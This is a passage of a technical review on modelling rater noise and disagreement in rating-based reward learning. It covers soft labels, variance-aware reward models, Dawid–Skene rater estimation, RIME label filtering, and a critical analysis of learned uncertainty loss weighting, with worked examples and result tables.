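$$2\min(P_{\text{low}},P_{\text{high}})\,(1-P_{\text{mid}}),$$

where the three probabilities are the shares of low, middle and high ratings. If 60% of the ratings of a fast, lurching run are "very good" and 40% are "bad", the index is 0.8. If every rating is "ok", it is 0. For comments with an index near 1, their models predicted only about 0.4.

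If several people rate each clip, the program can train on the distribution of their answers. Suppose three of five raters call a clip "good" and two call it "bad". A majority label sets the target probability of "good" to 1, while a soft label sets it to 0.6. With the soft label, the cross-entropy −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p) is lowest when p, the predicted probability of "good", is 0.6. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that the raters' vote shares estimate the probability of each label far better than any single vote does.

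Entering the five ratings as separate training examples gives the same total loss, so RbRL already learns from soft labels unless someone merges the ratings first. It still cannot reproduce a split between "very good" and "bad", because the class probabilities it computes from a single return have only one peak.

In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), training on the full distribution of raters' labels gave a calibration error (the gap between predicted and observed probabilities) of 0.019, compared with 0.082 for training on majority labels. Training on one label at a time, with each label appearing in proportion to its share of the ratings, worked as well as training on the full distribution, and worked better when each image had only a few raters.

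Much of the benefit may be available without retraining. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) takes a model trained on majority labels for cyberbullying severity and adjusts its output with 12 fitted parameters. This reduced the model's Brier score, which measures how far its output is from the raters' distribution, from 0.294 to 0.144. Training on the distributions reached 0.137, so the adjustment achieved about 95% of that improvement. Fitting the parameters still required labels from several raters for some of the comments.

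However, an adjustment that treats every item alike cannot show which items are uncertain. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), a few raters per item were enough to match the distribution of answers, but it took many to rank the items by uncertainty, which is what matters for heteroscedastic noise. Label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of probability away from each item's label, could not replace the extra raters.

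Some language-model developers assign soft labels by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues describe a method that gives the preferred reply a probability of 0.95 if the rater called it "significantly better" and 0.65 if they called it "negligibly better". These numbers are an arbitrary conversion of one rater's strength of preference and give no evidence of whether other people would agree.

### Why comparisons leave the noise undetermined

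A reward model can also predict a mean and a variance from comparisons. Suppose a person's impression of each item is normally distributed, with mean r and standard deviation s. The probability that they prefer item 1 to item 2 is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right).$$

Suppose a steady walk has r = 3 and s = 0.6, and a walk with a stumble has r = 2 and s = 0.8. The gap in means and the combined noise are both 1, so raters prefer the steady walk 84% of the time. Doubling all four numbers, or adding 10 to both means, leaves the 84% unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that collecting more comparisons does not remove this ambiguity. We therefore cannot tell from the comparisons whether a variance is large in absolute terms.

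Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding two anchors, labels that record whether an item exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 1.5 and 2.5, and that 93.3% of people's impressions of a clip exceed the first and 69.1% exceed the second. If the impressions are normally distributed, their mean is 1.5 standard deviations above the low threshold and 0.5 above the high one. The thresholds are therefore one standard deviation apart. Since they are also one unit apart, the standard deviation s is 1 and the mean r is 3. With only the low threshold, r = 2.25 and s = 0.5 would have fit equally well.

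For ratings, the boundaries between classes can serve as anchors. A scale of "bad", "neutral" and "good" has two boundaries, so enough ratings of one clip determine both its mean and its noise relative to those boundaries. If the scale has only "bad" and "good", the ratings determine only the ratio of the mean's distance from the single boundary to the noise.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets in which several people or AI judges had compared replies from language models. Without anchors, predicting a variance barely helped. On RewardBench, a standard test, a model trained on the MultiPref dataset chose the better reply 73.2% of the time, against 71.7% for an ordinary reward model. Anchors raised this to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on their source. On HelpSteer3 the figure rose from 78.7% to between 79.9% and 83.8%. On PersonalLLM the Brier score fell from 0.220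 to between 0.181 and 0.192. On HelpSteer2 anchors weakened the strong correlation between the predicted means and variances.

On a second test, one of the anchored models trained on MultiPref scored 58.2%, below the ordinary model's 59.3%. Training with half of the anchor labels kept most of the improvement on RewardBench.

Fixing the scale probably does not explain the higher accuracy, because doubling every mean and standard deviation does not change which reply has the higher mean. The anchors also add information about quality, since Fang and colleagues took them from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek models acting as judges. The ordinary models in the main comparison trained without this information. A control that learned from the same anchors with a fixed variance would separate the two explanations.

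In the theory, an anchor records one noisy human impression, but in the experiments a program produced the anchors by comparing each reply's single automatic score with the two thresholds. The fitted variance may therefore partly measure how badly the new reward model predicts that score, rather than how much people disagree.

### Leniency, scale and noise for each rater

Raters can differ even if all clips are equally hard to judge. A simple model gives rater j a leniency a, a scale c and a noise level s:

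$$y_{ij}=a_j+c_j\,q_i+\varepsilon_{ij},\qquad \varepsilon_{ij}\sim N(0,s_j^2).$$

Here q is the quality of clip i. Adding 1 to every leniency and adjusting the qualities to match would leave the predictions unchanged, so the experimenter has to fix a reference, for example by setting a = 0 and c = 1 for one rater.

In the earlier example, three people rated clips A, B and C twice, and rater 1 is the reference. Rater 1's averages were 3, 2.5 and 1. Rater 2 averaged 4, 3.5 and 2, which gives a leniency of 1 and a scale of 1. Rater 3, who seemed to want speed, gave 1, 2 and 4. The best-fitting scale for rater 3 is −1.46, so under the model, a high rating from rater 3 counts as evidence that a clip is bad.

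*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) allows such negative scales for people who compare language-model replies, and describes the behaviour as non-expert or even adversarial. Rater 3 may be neither, because the ratings fit someone who takes "good" to mean "fast" just as well as they fit someone deliberately reversing the scale.

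### Estimating the raters and the truth together

A rater's leniency and scale can't describe some errors, such as calling every doubtful clip "ok". A confusion matrix can represent these errors. For each true class, it lists the probability that a rater gives each label. Nobody observes the true class, but in 1979 Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate it together with the matrices.

Their method alternates between two calculations. It first uses the current matrices to compute the probability of each true class t for every clip,

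$$P(t\mid \text{labels})\propto \pi_t\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}},$$

where π is how common class t is and C is the probability that rater j gives the observed label to a clip of that class. It then recomputes the matrices from these probabilities. To start, it can use each clip's share of votes. The table shows one round with invented labels.

| Clip | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Share of "good" votes | Probability of "good" after one round |
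|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk walk | good | good | good | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Slow walk | good | good | bad | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Lurching run | bad | bad | good | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Fall | bad | bad | bad | 0.00 | 0.02 |

1. Add up the shares. The expected number of good clips is 1 + 0.67 + 0.33 + 0 = 2, so half the clips are good.
2. Compute each rater's matrix. Rater 1 said "good" to the two walks, which account for 1.67 of the 2 expected good clips. Rater 1's probability of recognising a good clip is therefore 1.67/2 = 0.83, and rater 2's is the same. Rater 3 said "good" to the brisk walk and the run, which gives 1.33/2 = 0.67. The figures for recognising bad clips are identical.
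3. Update the clips. If the slow walk is good, its three labels have a probability of 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.33 = 0.231. If it is bad, the probability is 0.17 × 0.17 × 0.67 = 0.019. The slow walk is therefore good with probability 0.231/(0.231 + 0.019), or about 0.93.

In the next round, rater 3's estimated accuracy falls to 0.53. It eventually settles at 0.50, the same as flipping a coin, while raters 1 and 2 reach 1.00.

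The resulting probabilities differ from the soft labels described earlier. Two of the three raters called the slow walk "good", but the method gives it a 0.93 probability of being good. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) makes the same distinction in describing the Dawid–Skene model as designed to explain away individual raters' inconsistencies.

Estimating a full confusion matrix for each rater can help more than estimating a single reliability score. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated raters and collected three, five or seven votes per item. Dawid–Skene, which estimates these matrices, recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote, while weighting raters by a single score barely helped. Without adversarial raters, Dawid–Skene's advantage shrank to 3.0 to 3.5 points.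 The simulation also favoured Dawid–Skene, because every item had a true label and the simulated raters erred independently.

Dawid–Skene does not account for item difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, which gives each rater an ability α and each item an ease β. The probability of a correct label is 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)). A rater with α = 2 labels an easy clip (β = 1.5) correctly 95% of the time and a hard one (β = 0.25) 62% of the time.

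### Reliability weights for language models

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied Dawid–Skene to comparisons of language-model replies in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. Each person can prefer the first reply, prefer the second or call them equal, so each confusion matrix has three rows and three columns. A person's reliability score is the average of the matrix's diagonal, which is 0.33 for someone who guesses at random. The method discards comparisons whose most probable true answer is a tie.

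It then weights the remaining comparisons by agreement. If p is the reliability-weighted share of votes for one reply and H(p) is its entropy, the agreement is s = 1 − H(p), and the training weight is ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1). With λ = 1 and equally reliable raters, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88, a 3-to-2 vote gets 0.51, and an even split gets 0.50. The weighting is therefore mild for a method that aims to prioritise reliable agreement, and most of the filtering comes from removing ties.

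On MultiPref, with 10,461 comparisons by 227 people, the average reliability was 0.646. Many people with scores below 0.4 had judged too few items for a stable estimate. The share of comparisons counted as ties rose from 12.3% with ordinary pooling to 29.0% on MultiPref, and from 11.7% to 31.9% on HelpSteer2.

Huang and colleagues added the method to three training procedures that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. With DPO, one of the three, the win rate of a Llama model trained on MultiPref rose from 43.7% to 46.6% on the Arena-Hard test. Across two datasets, two language models, three procedures and three measures, 32 of 36 results improved and 4 got slightly worse. The largest gains came with SimPO, which had performed very badly on HelpSteer2 without the method.

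Further tests with DPO suggest that the gain comes mainly from estimating the raters' confusion matrices. Doing this without the agreement weights gave 45.4% on Arena-Hard, compared with the original 43.7%, while using the weights alone gave 42.5%. Dropping the comparisons that people had marked as low in confidence did almost as well as estimating the matrices, at 45.2%, though the matrices had a larger lead on another measure.

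HelpSteer2 does not record who gave each answer, so Huang and colleagues used the answer's position in the list, from 0 to 5, in place of the rater's identity. The results still improved, so the gain is harder to attribute to knowledge of individual raters. Positions may differ systematically, as Huang and colleagues argue, but discarding contested comparisons could also help even if position carries little information about the rater.

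### Dropping suspect labels

Filtering needs neither repeated ratings nor several people per clip. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses the reward model's predictions to find suspect comparisons. If the loss on every trusted comparison is at most 0.2, the model gives the correct answer a probability of at least e^(−0.2) = 0.82. A wrong answer then gets a probability of at most 0.18, so its loss is at least 1.71.

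RIME sets aside comparisons whose loss exceeds this limit plus an allowance, which shrinks during training. The allowance protects correct labels for new behaviour, which can have a high loss because the model has not seen anything similar. If the loss exceeds 6.91, meaning the model gave the person's answer a probability below 0.001, RIME reverses the answer and trains on the reversed answer. Unlike a two-way choice, a rating on a five-class scale has no obvious reverse.

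Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE, the method it builds on. With 30% of the synthetic answers flipped, a simulated walker's return was 741 under RIME and 431 under PEBBLE, and a robot arm's success rate at pressing a button was 80% under RIME and 22% under PEBBLE. Averaged over error rates from 10% to 30%, RIME did better on five of six tasks and about equally well on the sixth.

Early mistakes in the filter can reinforce themselves because the model selects the answers it learns from. RIME therefore first trains the reward model to predict a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Without this step, the walker's return fell back to 457 when 30% of answers were wrong. The method also needs more answers as errors increase. At the 30% error rate, the walker scored 493 with 500 comparisons and 741 with 1,000.

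Five students without a background in robotics each tried to teach a simulated hopper to do backflips with 100 comparisons. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted a reward function written by experts, but RIME still learned consecutive backflips. Some of these contradictions, which Cheng and colleagues call errors, may have been differences of opinion about what makes a good backflip.

### When the majority defines the truth

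Dawid–Skene and RIME share a weakness: they work well only if the majority is right and mistakes are scattered. Dawid–Skene measures raters against the answers that most of them support, and RIME measures labels against a model trained on most of the labels.

This is often reasonable when a true answer exists, as it does for the type of tissue on a microscope slide but not for a gait. In *BayesPath* (2026), a version of Dawid–Skene estimated the errors of an AI model that identifies tissue on such slides. Without using any correct labels, it found the model's main confusions, such as mistaking heart for muscle.

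Rater 3 in the table, for example, called the two fast clips "good" and the slow walk and the fall "bad", as someone who wants speed would. If we add two more raters with the same taste, Dawid–Skene gives the three of them an accuracy of 1.00 and raters 1 and 2 an accuracy of 0.50, even though raters 1 and 2 are as careful as before.

The labels alone also don't determine which clips are good and which are bad. Swapping "good" and "bad" in the hidden ratings of all clips fits the labels equally well if each rater's matrix changes to match. Starting the calculation from the vote shares selects the version in which most raters are right. *VGGSounder* (2025), which labels what people can see and hear in videos, instead fixes the answers for a trusted subset of items. For gaits, the experimenter would have to decide whose preferences the trusted answers represent.

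Huang and colleagues say that their hidden true preference is a statistical summary and need not be objectively correct. But their algorithm still gives less influence to people who depart from that summary, which can change the average rating as well as the noise. For example, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters gave more permissive harm ratings, so reducing those raters' influence would make a harm model stricter.

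Hidden repeats can distinguish a consistent minority from careless raters. A rater with an accuracy of 0.50 who was guessing would give the same label again only half the time. If rater 3 repeats 95% of their labels, their low accuracy reflects disagreement with the others, and the experimenter should look at what rater 3 values before reducing their influence.

### Which data separate which kinds of noise

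Dawid–Skene requires at least three raters per clip. When two raters each choose between two labels, there are four possible pairs of answers, whose frequencies give three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns, one for the proportion of good clips and two for each rater. With three raters, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns, which is just enough if the raters' errors are independent.

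| Ratings collected | Can be estimated | Stays mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| One per clip, from one rater | How the scatter differs between kinds of clip | Rating noise and the model's poor fit |
| One per clip, from several raters | Leniency as well, if each rater gets a random selection of clips | Rating noise, differences in taste and poor fit |
| Several raters per clip, once each | Leniency, scale and agreement with the group | Rating noise and stable differences in taste |
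| One rater, with hidden repeats | That rater's noise | The rater's lasting bias and the clip's quality |
| Several raters, with hidden repeats | Rating noise, leniency and lasting disagreement | Different values and different readings of the question |

The first row shows why a heteroscedastic reward model needs care. When each clip has only one rating, the model can estimate a variance only by pooling clips that it represents similarly, including clips that the rater had good reason to rate differently.

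Only some clips need to be rated more than once or by more than one person. Suppose three people can give 140 ratings each. Each could rate 100 clips that nobody else sees and a shared set of 20 clips twice. The 300 separate clips give the reward model varied training data, and the 20 shared ones show how the raters differ. The 60 repeated pairs estimate the average noise variance with a standard error of about 18%.

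## Weighting classification and regression by learned uncertainty

Wu and colleagues presented a method at a 2025 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning that learns just two uncertainty parameters, one for a loss that treats the rating as a category and one for a loss that treats it as a number. Estimating a noise level for each clip or rater would require repeated ratings or several raters per clip, and their method uses neither.

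### A category and a distance

Wu and colleagues base their method on the claim that someone who rates a clip of a walking robot picks a label such as "good" and also judges how far the walk is from an internal standard of quality. They argue that a reward model trained only to predict the label misses the judgement of distance, so they train it on both. The claim is plausible, though they cite no study of raters to support it. Range-frequency theory also holds that a label starts out as a position on a continuous scale.

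However, the rater reports only the label, not any distance they may have had in mind, so the program has to compute the number for the regression from the label. Both objectives therefore learn from the same information.

RbRL's classification loss already accounts for distance through the rating boundaries. The regression adds a fixed target return for each class, which builds in an assumption about how far apart the classes are.

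### From rating class to target return

Wu and colleagues compute the target return of a segment with rating class y as

$$R=\log\Big(1+\alpha\sum_t y\Big).$$

The sum runs over the segment's steps, and α is a scaling factor, which they set to 0.5. Since the segment has only one rating, the sum adds the same class number once per step. For a 50-step segment in class 1, the target is log(1 + 0.5 × 50) = log 26 = 3.26. If the formula used the rating only once, the target would be log 1.5 = 0.41.

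| Class | Target, single rating | Gap from class below | Target, 50 steps | Gap from class below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | 0 | |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 3.93 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 4.33 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 4.62 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.15 | 4.84 | 0.22 |

Wu and colleagues do not state the segment length. The table uses 50 steps because White and colleagues used that length in one set of runs. Length mainly affects the lowest gap, between classes 0 and 1, which grows from 3.26 to 3.93 with 100 steps. The gap between classes 1 and 2 stays almost the same, at 0.68.

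Squared error magnifies these differences. With 50 steps, giving a class 0 segment the return of class 1 adds 10.6 to the loss, while giving a class 4 segment the return of class 3 adds 0.08. The loss therefore heavily penalizes confusing complete failure with anything better, but barely penalizes confusing "good" with "very good". This may suit early training, when the agent mostly fails, but later training depends on the distinctions at the top of the scale.

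Wu and colleagues use the logarithm to compress large values, which they say keeps training stable when a random policy fills the data with low ratings. They did not estimate the spacing between targets from ratings, so it may not match how any rater spaces the labels.

The uneven gaps also make the two objectives conflict. Suppose there are four classes and the reward model matches every 50-step target exactly. RbRL rescales the returns to 0, 0.75, 0.91 and 1. With boundaries halfway between these values and k = 30, the noise constant that Wu and colleagues use, RbRL assigns a class 3 segment only a 55% probability of being in class 3, and a class 2 segment a 49% probability of being in class 2. Evenly spaced returns would raise these figures to 92% and 89%. The reward model cannot minimise both losses at once, even with perfectly consistent ratings, so the weights determine which spacing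 it is closer to.

### Where the combined loss comes from

The full loss is

$$L=\frac{L_{\text{CE}}}{2\lambda_{\text{cls}}^2}+\log\lambda_{\text{cls}}+\frac{L_{\text{reg}}}{2\lambda_{\text{reg}}^2}+\log\lambda_{\text{reg}},$$

where L_CE is RbRL's cross-entropy and L_reg is the squared difference between the predicted and target returns. Training adjusts both λs along with the reward model.

The formula comes from *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (Kendall, Gal and Cipolla, 2017). In multi-task learning, a shared model learns several tasks at the same time (Crawshaw, 2020, *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks*). Kendall and colleagues trained a network to predict, for each pixel in a photograph of a street, what kind of object it showed, which individual object it belonged to and how far away it was. The results depended heavily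 on the weight given to each loss, and testing one set of weights often took days.

If the weights in a weighted sum of losses were learned directly, training could lower the sum by shrinking every weight to zero. Kendall and colleagues therefore derived the weights from likelihoods, which include a penalty for shrinking them. For regression, they use the earlier loss for normally distributed noise, with one standard deviation σ for the whole task and log σ as the penalty. Replacing σ with λ gives the regression half of the combined loss.

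For classification, the network outputs a score f for each class, and a scaled softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(c)=\frac{e^{f_c/\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{f_j/\sigma^2}} .$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 when σ² = 1. When σ² = 2, they are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A larger σ² therefore makes the predictions less certain. Taking the negative logarithm and separating out the ordinary cross-entropy, computed with σ = 1, gives

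$$-\log p(c)=\frac{L_{\text{CE}}}{\sigma^2}+\log\frac{\sum_j e^{f_j/\sigma^2}}{\big(\sum_j e^{f_j}\big)^{1/\sigma^2}} .$$

Kendall and colleagues replace the last term with log σ. The replacement is exact when σ = 1, and they report that it improved their results. For the scores above and σ² = 2, the exact term is 0.48 and log σ is 0.35. The difference can become much larger, because the exact term never exceeds the logarithm of the number of classes (1.10 for three classes), while log σ has no upper limit.

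In RbRL, the scores are the exponents in the class formula, −k(R − bᵢ)(R − bᵢ₊₁), so dividing them by σ² is the same as dividing k by σ². Training with the exact scaled softmax would therefore have learned the noise constant k, which Wu and colleagues fix at 30. With the approximation, k stays at 30 and the learned parameter only changes the weight of the classification loss.

Kendall and colleagues multiply the likelihoods of a pixel's depth and its object class, which are separate measurements. Applying their derivation to ratings also counts each rating twice, because a segment's rating class and its target return come from the same answer, and the class determines the target exactly. The combined loss is therefore not the negative log-likelihood of the ratings under any single model of a rater, and it is safer to treat it as a weighted sum whose weights are set automatically.

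### The best λ for a given loss

To find that rule, hold a loss L fixed and minimise its part of the formula over λ:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\left(\frac{L}{2\lambda^2}+\log\lambda\right)=-\frac{L}{\lambda^3}+\frac{1}{\lambda}=0,\qquad \lambda^2=L .$$

The weight 1/(2λ²) is then 1/(2L). Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning*, derive the same weight for both squared error and cross-entropy. After weighting, each loss contributes exactly one half, and the total becomes

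$$1+\tfrac12\log\big(L_{\text{CE}}\,L_{\text{reg}}\big).$$

Kendall and colleagues use the classification term L/σ² + log σ, without the factor of one half that Wu and colleagues use. This makes no difference to training once σ reaches its best value, because the best σ² is then 2L and the weight 1/σ² is 1/(2L), the same as with the factor. Only the value of σ changes, by a factor of √2.

Two invented moments in training show how the weights change as the reward model improves.

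| | Loss | Best λ | Weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early: classification | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| Early: regression | 0.30 | 0.55 | 1.67 | 0.5 |
| Later: classification | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| Later: regression | 0.06 | 0.24 | 8.33 | 0.5 |

The total falls from 1 + ½ log 0.36 = 0.49 to 1 + ½ log 0.036 = −0.66. The regression loss falls fivefold and the classification loss only twofold, so regression's weight rises from four to ten times that of classification, even though the raters have not changed.

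Halving either loss lowers the total by 0.35, however large that loss is, so the reduction depends on proportional improvement. At its best value, an objective's λ is just the square root of that objective's current loss, although Wu and colleagues describe a small λ as confidence in the objective.

For classification, this also differs from what the exact scaled softmax would give. Suppose that, on a two-class scale, one model correctly predicts a 99% chance that its segments are rated "good", and another correctly predicts a 50% chance. Both models' probabilities are already correct, so the exact formula gives σ = 1 for both. The approximate formula of Wu and colleagues gives λ² = 0.056 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

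In practice, gradient descent moves λ gradually, so λ can lag behind the losses. Kendall and colleagues train log σ² instead of σ, which avoids division by zero and gives a convex problem with a single minimum. The lag can still be long. When Kirchdorfer and colleagues trained the same network from two sets of initial loss weights, the two sets took about 100 of the 400 training epochs (passes through the data) to converge.

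Wu and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.00005 and give no separate rate for λ. If they trained λ at that rate with Adam, a common optimiser that moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate per update, λ would take about 15,000 updates to move from 1 to 0.24. They do not publish the values λ reached, so we do not know how close it came to the optimum.

### The effect of units

Changing the units of the returns changes the best value of λ but does not affect training when λ is at that value. If an experimenter multiplies all predicted and target returns by 10, the squared error rises from 0.30 to 30 and the best λ from 0.55 to 5.5. The regression weight falls from 1.67 to 0.0167, which exactly cancels the increase in the loss. Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) prove this invariance in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* and suggest that it explains why the method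 works well with depths in either metres or centimetres.

This is an advantage over fixed weights, which the experimenter would have to change along with the units. But it also means the two λs are not comparable, because one depends on squared units of return and the other on the logarithm of a probability. So λ_reg < λ_cls does not show that the regression is more trustworthy.

The choice of target formula has a similar but larger effect. If ratings are spread evenly over four classes, an untrained reward model that predicts the average target for every segment has a squared error of 0.12 with the single-rating targets and 2.91 with the 50-step targets. A model that gives each class a probability of 0.25 has a cross-entropy of 1.39. The best weights for these losses are as follows.

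| Targets | Classification weight | Regression weight |
|---|---|---|
| Single rating | 0.36 | 4.26 |
| Summed over 50 steps | 0.36 | 0.17 |

For the same ratings, regression gets about 12 times the weight of classification with the single-rating targets, but only about half the weight of classification with the 50-step targets.

Adam complicates the effect of any weighting because it divides each update by a running measure of the gradient's size. If a parameter affects only one objective, multiplying that objective by a constant does not change the parameter's updates. Elich and colleagues show that this holds for the final layers specific to each task, but not for the layers that the tasks share. In Wu and colleagues' method, both losses depend on the same predicted return, so their relative weights affect the whole reward model.

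### When a loss nears zero

As a loss approaches zero, its weight grows without limit. A regression loss of 0.06 has a weight of 8.3, and one of 0.0006 has a weight of 833. The correction therefore grows as the error shrinks, as it does with predicted variances in Seitzer and colleagues' work, but here this affects a whole objective instead of single points.

A negative total loss is harmless in itself, since training only needs to lower it. The risk is that a large enough network overfits by memorising a fixed set of ratings. This can bring the training loss for one objective close to zero, and that objective then dominates training.

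Kirchdorfer and colleagues saw this happen on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as baldness or eyeglasses. With learned uncertainty weights, the training loss fell almost to zero on most attributes, and the network performed best on validation data after an average of 6 of the 100 epochs. Its average test error was 9.26%, compared with 9.00% for equal weights. Equal weighting gives each attribute 2.5% of the total weight, but within 20 epochs the learned weights gave 14% to "wearing hat".

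One remedy is to change the penalty. *Transfer learning based physics-informed neural networks for solving inverse problems* (2022) replaces log λ² with log(1 + λ²), so that the loss cannot become negative. If we make the same change here, writing log λ as ½ log λ² first, the best λ² becomes

$$\lambda^2=\frac{L+\sqrt{L^2+4L}}{2},$$

which is close to √L when L is small. The weight for a loss of 0.06 falls from 8.3 to 1.8, and for a loss of 0.0006 it falls from 833 to 20. The weight still has no upper limit, but the correction for a small error now stays roughly constant instead of growing.

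However, adding 1 inside the logarithm makes the weighting depend on the units of the returns again. If all returns were ten times as large, the loss of 0.06 would become 6 and its weight would become 0.073. Because the loss is 100 times larger, this weight is equivalent to 7.3 in the old units, which gives the loss about four times the influence it had with the original returns.

Kirchdorfer and colleagues propose a different remedy. They calculate 1/L for each objective directly, which removes the lag, and then pass these values through a softmax so that the weights add up to 1. No weight can exceed 1, however small the loss. But the experimenter must tune the softmax temperature, and the best value ranged from 2 to 100 across their datasets.

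### Results on six control tasks

Wu and colleagues tested their method on six simulated control tasks. The simplest was balancing a pole on a cart, with five numbers describing the state and one for the action. The hardest was controlling a four-legged robot, with 78 numbers for the state and 12 for the action. The others were catching a ball in a cup, spinning an object with a finger, and controlling the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Walker.

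For each task, the researchers used scales with two to six classes, for 30 settings in total. Each setting had 2,000 synthetic ratings, all from early in training, and the researchers chose the class boundaries by hand for each task. They trained the agents for 4 million steps and repeated each setting 10 times.

They compared five alternatives with their own method:

- RbRL, which uses only the classification loss.
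- PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the true reward.
- Both losses with fixed weights of 0.5 each.
- The classification loss alone, with a learned λ.
- The regression loss alone, with a learned λ.

Wu and colleagues report that their method consistently beat RbRL and, with a suitable number of classes, beat PPO on every task. It also beat the fixed weights and the single losses in most settings. The exceptions were in the pole-balancing and Walker tasks with two and four classes, where equal weights did slightly better or regression alone did marginally better. They call these differences minimal. Equal weights generally did better than either loss alone.

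The advantage over RbRL is the most convincing result, since it held across tasks and numbers of classes. It suggests that adding the regression targets helps. Their uneven spacing may even be part of the reason, if the largest gain in these tasks comes from separating failure from everything else.

The comparison with PPO is weaker because it uses whichever number of classes worked best. If the two methods were equally good and only chance separated their averages, the best of five averages would beat PPO's one average five times out of six on any given task, and on all six tasks about a third of the time. Christiano and colleagues found that a learned reward was easier to train on than the true one on one of their tasks, so the result is possible, but it needs a test with the number of classes chosen in advance.

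The classification-only version offers a check that Wu and colleagues do not discuss. Because this version has only one loss, λ changes the size of the updates but not the balance between objectives, so it should learn much the same reward as RbRL. Any gap between the two would show how much of the other differences could come from update size and chance.

Wu and colleagues conclude that learning the weights dynamically is "critical for achieving optimal performance across tasks". Their experiments do not establish this, because they tried only one pair of fixed weights, 0.5 and 0.5. Equal weights are not neutral, because the balance between classification and regression also depends on the scale of the targets, which differs about 25-fold in squared error between the single-rating and 50-step formulas. A fixed ratio of 1 to 4 or 1 to 10 might have matched or beaten the learned weights.

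### Learned weights against tuned ones

Researchers in multi-task learning have studied this question in more detail and have often found fixed weights hard to beat. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared several specialised training methods with simply adding up the losses. With standard precautions against overfitting, the plain sum matched or beat the specialised methods in both supervised and reinforcement learning. On a task with two overlapping handwritten digits, for example, the confidence intervals of all the methods overlapped.

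Kurin and colleagues concentrate on methods that use each task's gradient separately. They also tested random loss weights, but left out methods that only reweight the losses by a deterministic rule. However, one method they tested, IMTL, includes a step that minimises

$$e^{s}L-s$$

for each task. If we write s = −2 log λ, this is exactly twice the expression that Wu and colleagues minimise. The evidence is still indirect, because IMTL combines this step with another that adjusts the gradients.

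Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tried a range of fixed weights instead of only equal ones. They trained models to translate English into two languages at once, such as French and Chinese, and plotted the loss on one language against the loss on the other. The results of the dynamic methods, including IMTL, all fell on the same curve as those of the fixed weights. In most runs, the dynamic weights barely changed during training.

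For French and Romanian, which had far less training data, fixed weights beat every dynamic method on new text. The best models gave one language a weight of about 0.3 and the other 0.7, while the dynamic methods kept the weights close to equal.

Xin and colleagues also explain how papers can report gains that later disappear. For fixed weights on CelebA, they found published error rates ranging from 8.71% to 9.99%, a wider spread than most claimed improvements. In their own tests, results varied six to seven times as much across only three learning rates as across random seeds. Wu and colleagues repeated each setting 10 times but used the same learning rate for every method, so their repetitions do not rule out that another learning rate would have changed the ranking.

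Neither study tested the weighting of Kendall and colleagues by itself. Kirchdorfer and colleagues tested it that way and tuned the learning rate separately for every method. The table gives the average percentage by which a shared network did worse than separate networks for each task, so lower numbers are better and negative ones mean that sharing helped. Cityscapes contains street scenes with two tasks, and NYUv2 contains indoor scenes with three. SegNet and the ResNets are standard image networks, and ResNet-101 is the largest of them.

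| Data and network | Equal weights | Learned uncertainty weights | Tuned fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, SegNet | 59.9 | 9.0 | 1.9 |
| Cityscapes, ResNet-50 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Cityscapes, ResNet-101 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| NYUv2, SegNet | 4.6 | −0.3 | −5.3 |
| NYUv2, ResNet-50 | −7.1 | −7.2 | −9.7 |
| NYUv2, ResNet-101 | −10.1 | −10.4 | −12.5 |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | −2.4 | −0.1 | too many weights to tune |

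Learned weights beat equal weights on both sets of scenes, though only slightly on NYUv2 with the larger networks. They did worse than equal weights on CelebA. Tuned fixed weights beat learned weights in four of the six settings where both were available. Comparing learned weights only with equal weights would have made them look much stronger than they are, especially on Cityscapes with SegNet.

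Kirchdorfer and colleagues were proposing a replacement for the older method, so they had an interest in showing its weaknesses. Their own method came first or second in every setting in the table. They also found that the choice of weighting mattered less in larger networks. On NYUv2, the gap between the best and worst methods shrank from 13.0 points with SegNet to 3.1 with ResNet-101.

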